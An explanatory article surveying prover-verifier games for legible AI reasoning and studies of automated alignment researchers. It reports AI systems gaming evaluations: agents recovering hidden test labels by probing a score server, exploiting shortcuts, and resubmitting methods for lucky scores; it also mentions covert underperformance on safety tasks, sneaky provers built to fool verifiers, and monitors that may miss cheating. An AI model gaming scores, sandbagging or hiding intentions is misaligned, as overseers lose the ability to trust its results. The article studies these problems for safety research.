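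The table applies the rule to four solutions to the Shawna problem. The scores are invented, and for simplicity the prover writes the same four solutions in both roles.

| Solution | *V′* | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear working, answer 45 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Ages misread, answer 75 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rambling working, answer 45 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Slip in arithmetic, answer 36 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

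This rule differs most from training for correctness alone in the third row, where the helpful prover receives a penalty for a right answer with unconvincing working.

The team also tried a rule that gave a flat penalty to any solution whose answer did not fit the role, and gave all other solutions the verifier's score. Training went worse, probably because the two roles quickly settled into different styles. The verifier could then tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by their style, without checking any mathematics. Under the main rule, a small classifier could also tell the roles apart easily in the first round, but by the last round its accuracy was close to chance.

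### Why the game needs a sneaky prover

The sneaky prover exposes weaknesses in the verifier, and the next verifier trains on them, so the same tricks stop working. Without the sneaky prover, the verifier would see only the mistakes the helpful prover happens to make, and the helpful prover could raise its score by exploiting whatever the verifier had failed to learn.

The verifiers became harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained separate attackers that shared no weights with the helpful prover. After round zero, no attacker fooled the verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. The verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round four.

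There is less evidence that people benefit from the sneaky role. In a variant without roles, the prover's reward was the verifier's score, much as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. This made the verifiers somewhat more robust, but human judges did no better on the later solutions than on the early ones. That comparison comes from a small pilot study with design flaws, so the support for the sneaky role is mainly the argument for it and the verifiers' results.

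The method also needs a suitable size gap between the prover and the verifier. With a verifier a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable. One prover's solution to the Shawna problem rambled about "useful notations" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the answers were good, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can simulate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. A strong student that can predict its weak supervisor's errors poses much the same problem. The team could not rule out that it had chosen poor training settings for these model sizes.

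### What the human judges caught

In the main human study, 75 paid contractors judged whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and did not find out how well they had done. Each worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. In each round, the researchers left out about a third of the problems because a prover gave only right or only wrong answers to them. They also excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

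The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end they did as well as they had on the starting model's solutions, even though the prover solved many more problems. The method preserved the legibility that a model loses when it is trained only for correctness. The "improve" in the paper's title holds only in comparison with earlier rounds and with the model trained only for correctness, because the final solutions were no easier to check than the starting model's.

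The result for sneaky solutions is less certain. The contractors caught a fairly high share of them at first and fewer in later rounds. This fits how the solutions changed, since early ones often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with a flaw in one place. But the figures come from the same flawed pilot, in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, with a minute per solution. They may have caught fewer because they were tired, or their growing experience may have hidden a larger decline. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the body of the paper, but their abstract reports the decline without a caveat.

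If the decline is real, it suggests that the small verifier and the contractors have similar blind spots, which is the assumption behind using the verifier as a stand-in for people. It is also a problem for soundness, because people, unlike the verifier, are not trained to catch each new trick. A developer would offer users only the helpful prover, so this matters little unless the model has some incentive of its own to mislead them. The researchers suggest using the sneaky prover's output to train models that criticize solutions.

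### The price in accuracy

Training for legibility made the prover less accurate. OpenAI reports that it achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the 2024 figures as about 60% of problems solved, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax.

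"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" suggests that its experiment may overstate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write legibly. The prover worked out the answer and explained it in the same text, so training it to write clearly also constrained how it reasoned. The paper proposes letting one model reason without that constraint and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

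Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness, then kept it fixed. A separate translator rewrote the solver's solutions and was rewarded for being convincing when the solver was right and penalized for it when the solver was wrong. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers. On a similar set of grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the 2024 method got 22.3%.

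The loss of accuracy had almost disappeared, but the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. The models were small and older, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator, and the older method could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of its poor score. They also ran no human study. The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but nobody has measured whether people judge them more accurately. The experiment therefore shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but not how much legibility it adds.

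### A readable solution and a record of reasoning

A translator's solution may have little to do with how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver. Their translations did so 99.8% of the time on test problems. Other researchers usually call a language model's explanation faithful only if it reflects how the model reasoned, which is a much stronger requirement.

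Kirchner and colleagues distinguished legibility, which lets a reader check a result, from explainability, which accounts for how the model got there. The difference hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a valid derivation is valid however the model found it. It matters when people want to know about the model itself. If a coding assistant chooses an unusual design and gives a clear, correct argument that the program works, the argument does not show why the assistant chose that design. Kirchner and colleagues also warned that training the reasoning to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions. Using a separate translator avoids that pressure and leaves the original reasoning available for inspection.

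That reasoning is not necessarily easy to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected more than 84,000 reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, from 12 open models. They gave weaker models increasingly long portions of each trace and measured how often those models then reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh on this measure, but two of the four most accurate came first and third. Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and this measure was weakly negative, at −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest. The measure also uses only traces that led to correct answers, so it doesn't test whether a weaker model would notice a wrong one.

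### Harder problems

The 2024 experiments covered a single set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Kirchner and colleagues listed this as a limitation and wanted to try the method on harder mathematics, programming and people's preferences. They expect it to work for any task with a finite set of possible answers, if a model can justify its answer in words. It would be of little use for recognizing faces, which people do easily but can hardly explain.

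Others have since extended this kind of adversarial training. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) study how a weak but trusted verifier can learn from a strong, untrusted prover on tasks beyond the verifier's ability. Their experiments include checking code with language models. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the game to single steps of a solution. A sneaky generator corrupts a correct step, and a critic has to spot the error. A corrupted step counts only if a model that succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step never succeeds from the corrupted one. Training raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning, from 70.8% to 77.7%. The critic also helped other models solve competition problems far harder than those in GSM. This is good evidence that the game can train better checkers for harder mathematics,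 but Chen and colleagues did not train models to write solutions that are easier for people to read.

The most important open question about the method is whether legibility to a small model carries over to people on harder work. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that it carried over at all, and called for more extensive human studies. Kirchner told VentureBeat, for *OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better* (2024), that judging answers reliably might become "very tricky" for people once models exceed human intelligence. The 2024 study provides little evidence about that situation, because its contractors were short of time and most adults could check a grade-school problem with a few more minutes. Clearer writing may not help a reader who does not understand the mathematics in a research proof.

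Small verifiers have a similar limit. *Trust but Verify* (2026) studies exchanges between provers and verifiers without training either further. It warns that a verifier near the limit of its competence may accept flawed arguments or reject sound ones. The method did well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover. If the verifier in a training game lacks that knowledge, its score will reward flawed arguments that it accepts as sound.

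*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent built mainly to find correct solutions to open mathematical problems. Several mathematicians found its proofs dense and thought they would need expanding for readers outside the subfield. *ProofCouncil* proposes adding agents that supply missing background and rewrite the proofs, which is close to the translator Kirchner and colleagues had suggested.

The method also needs known answers, both to train the verifier and to decide which solutions count as correct. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to be legible in many areas with known answers would stay legible in areas without them, but they had only one dataset and could not test this. They also suggested replacing some of the known answers with other signals, such as whether a model consistently gives the same answer.

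Computer-checked proofs offer a more reliable substitute, at least in mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to label the steps of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels did better than verifiers trained the same way on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels. Once trained, they can check ordinary prose without Lean. The approach depends on translating an argument into a form a computer can check, which nobody knows how to do for a research proposal or an essay.

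## Automated alignment research and work that is hard to grade

Developers want AI systems to do alignment research, so research proposals are becoming a practical test of supervision. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments. Kirchner co-wrote two studies of AARs in 2026, both on problems where a computer could score the results.

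The case for automating alignment research is that human researchers are few and slow. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that AI systems as good as the best human experts could do that work much faster. Wen and colleagues argue more modestly that agents should take over well-specified problems so that researchers have more time for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement.

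The case against automating alignment research is that people may not notice an automated researcher's errors. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which agents help build the safety case (the evidence and argument for safety) for each new generation of agents. They argue that this could convince people that a severely misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Sabotage is a further risk. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses evidence of something like it in a current model.

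### Nine agents on one problem

In the earlier study, from April, agents closed almost the whole performance gap on the weak-to-strong problem. Wen and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents over five days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents worked separately but shared findings and code. They sent their predictions to a server that returned only a score.

The researchers found most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive but a few alien. One of the alien methods kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's own grouping of them, and reached a PGR of 0.75. The team also applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming. The better one worked on both, but the other failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

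The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. In programming, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also recovered some of the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions, so testing on those questions would not have exposed them.

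### Repairing ten failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a different job, with more safeguards, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time, and had to find training methods that made small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) behave better.

For each failure, four "librarian" agents first surveyed the published methods. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel, each repeating the same cycle:

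1. The agent reads the survey, the leaderboard and its own notes from earlier attempts, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes a short paper describing its top choice. The system freezes this text before any result exists, so the agent cannot invent a rationale afterwards.
3. One monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data, copies the behaviour of the agent or another frontier model, or generates data with a larger model. Another checks that the code matches the paper.
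4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a data-centre chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result for the others to build on.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. For a typical failure, the agents tried roughly 150 methods, using about 75 chip-hours of training.

The score is the share of "safety headroom" that a method closes. On one benchmark, where 1 is a perfect score, it is

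headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained target model's score. This resembles PGR, with a perfect score in place of the strong model's ceiling. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results.

Suppose a model starts at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 on three benchmarks, and training raises it to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. It has closed 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5 of the gap to a perfect score. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 46%. If the second benchmark had stayed at 0.6, the mean would have been zero however much the other two improved, so a method has to help on every benchmark. It also fails if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

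The table gives the best result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
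| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
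| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The agents could have found methods that worked only on these benchmarks, so the researchers kept another benchmark hidden for each failure. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection had the model use software tools, which the visible ones did not. For all ten failures, the leading method improved on the untrained model's score on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then applied the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

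Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is the cleanest of the tests because they did not use its results to choose methods. The trained models were safer on almost every type of failure and conversation length. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods that agents optimized against only one did not generalize.

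In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing the Petri score in this experiment, so Petri no longer provided an independent test.

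Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the cases, so the count may miss cheating that this model does not recognize.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. The contributors had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of work, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

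The comparison favours the agents because the people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Keeping the best also selects for lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. If a single benchmark does not improve, the whole score is zero, so some of those ideas may have needed only a small revision.

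Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison either. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. Cost is a good argument for this, since an agent used about $4 of computing an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Anthropic's website summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, is less careful. It says automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers 20%, which appears to compare the agents' best ideas with the average human idea.

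Starting from human ideas did not help the agents. The researchers started each of 30 runs with one of the human ideas, which the agents had to implement first and could then improve or abandon. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either.

In the April study, by contrast, giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. Those directions were deliberately vague, and they kept the agents from all converging on a few approaches such as self-training. In August the agents received specific proposals, and they already had the survey of published methods.

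That survey also limits what the August result can show about human ideas in general, because the agents could do without 28 researchers' new suggestions but relied heavily on other researchers' published work. Without the survey, the headroom closed in a run on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run. On the same failure, 98% of the methods the agents proposed followed a technique that Jerry Wei and colleagues had published in 2023, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers.

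### What the benchmarks leave out

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because researchers spend a lot of time repeatedly proposing a fix, training a model and checking it. They also wanted to judge fixes by a benchmark rather than rely on a fallible person. This avoids the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but only because it leaves out the kind of research where that danger arises.

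Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their capability checks could miss damage to abilities such as programming.

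People also have to decide which scores are worth raising. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the LessWrong writer frmsaul wants the community to build more safety tasks with numerical scores, so that agents can take them over and people can work on the rest. But frmsaul accepts that some questions are hard to turn into scored tasks, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

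Even a task with a score can be hard to supervise. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled code submissions, and researchers who read them often formed the wrong impression. The models also often misunderstood what a task was for while raising its score. The short papers in the August study partly address this problem by letting people see what an agent tried and why. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas people struggle to verify, and they suggest training the agents to make their work easy to understand.

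### Judging a research proposal

*TASTE* (Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge which research proposals are worth pursuing, a judgement people need in order to delegate more open-ended research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail in use. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and a model has to pick the higher-scored one.

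The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues put human performance at 77%, based on the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking means little.

Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A model that does much worse than chance is applying a consistent but wrong standard, which developers may be able to correct. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points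 on those 18 pairs.

The human figure also needs care, because before discussion researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose clearly above chance only after discussion, and only for judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident. In the LessWrong thread on *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. A commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal. *TASTE* is therefore some evidence that models judge proposals poorly, and stronger evidence that experts also find it hard.

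Models do much better when the research question is fixed and the outcome has a score. Dane Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) gave models eight research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

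Models still have difficulty proposing research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities. But this comparison measures how well a model anticipates a field, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against the model.

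Wen and colleagues doubt that automated researchers need taste if only the final result matters, since trying many different ideas may work as well. That is plausible when every attempt gets a reliable score, but without one, somebody still has to decide which ideas were good.

### An experiment on slop

Kirchner ran into the same difficulty when trying to improve AI-written prose. Their June 2026 essay *On Slop* argues that people use "slop" to mean both bad thought and a recognizable AI style. Bad thought, meaning writing that is superficial, contradictory or incoherent, existed long before language models. Removing the AI style doesn't fix the thinking, so the two problems need different remedies.

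Kirchner first had a model write five versions of a paragraph from an earlier post, all from the same notes, and had a model judge pick the best. Kirchner thought the winner was worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human-written text with model rewrites, Kirchner preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the judge preferred it in 5%. The judge's training may have led it to rate the AI style as good writing. If so, asking it for more ratings would only repeat the error.

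Reversing the judge's choice would not fix this. Let *F(x)* be the chance that a draft scores below *x*. The highest of *n* independent drafts scores below *x* with probability *F(x)*ⁿ, and the lowest does so with probability 1 − (1 − *F(x)*)ⁿ. Kirchner notes that picking the lowest-scoring draft is the mirror image of picking the highest only if the scores are spread symmetrically.

Combining narrower checks worked better. A mechanical detector counted words and patterns typical of AI prose, and several model critics each looked for one kind of fault in the reasoning. When the critics flagged a sentence, a model rewrote it, and the system rejected any edit that raised the detector's count. After six rounds the count was usually near zero, and the critics found fewer serious faults, though they almost always found something.

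Kirchner then compared three unlabeled versions of each of 40 new paragraphs. Kirchner clearly preferred the system's output to a frontier model's single rewrite, and chose it about as often as the human original. Kirchner was the only rater and recognized some of the originals, so the test shows only that the method suited one person's taste. The method was also expensive, with the month's experiments costing about $300.

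Kirchner used this result to answer the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. In Kirchner's summary, Lambert's essay "Lossy Self-Improvement" argues that AI systems improving AI will not lead to a very rapid takeoff, partly because the research they can automate is too narrow. Lambert says a model can raise a single score, but real research has to improve many things that conflict with one another. He gives writing as an example of something AI cannot do for this reason. Kirchner replies that removing slop also depends on taste, yet a simple loop of testing and revision made quick progress.

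The August study is better evidence against the part about conflicting goals. Its agents had to improve several benchmarks at once without harming general abilities, and in some runs they worked on all ten failures together. But each of those goals had a score. In Kirchner's writing experiment, a person could read two paragraphs and tell which was better, which was almost as useful as a score and let Kirchner discover that the first judge was wrong.

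Kirchner concedes that this is harder when evaluation is difficult or expensive, because errors are hard to catch. In high-stakes work such as alignment, those errors could be catastrophic, so he considers better ways to supervise hard-to-evaluate tasks a high priority. A reviewer of an alignment proposal may not be able to tell when a judge is wrong, and the researchers in TASTE often disagreed about which of two proposals was better.
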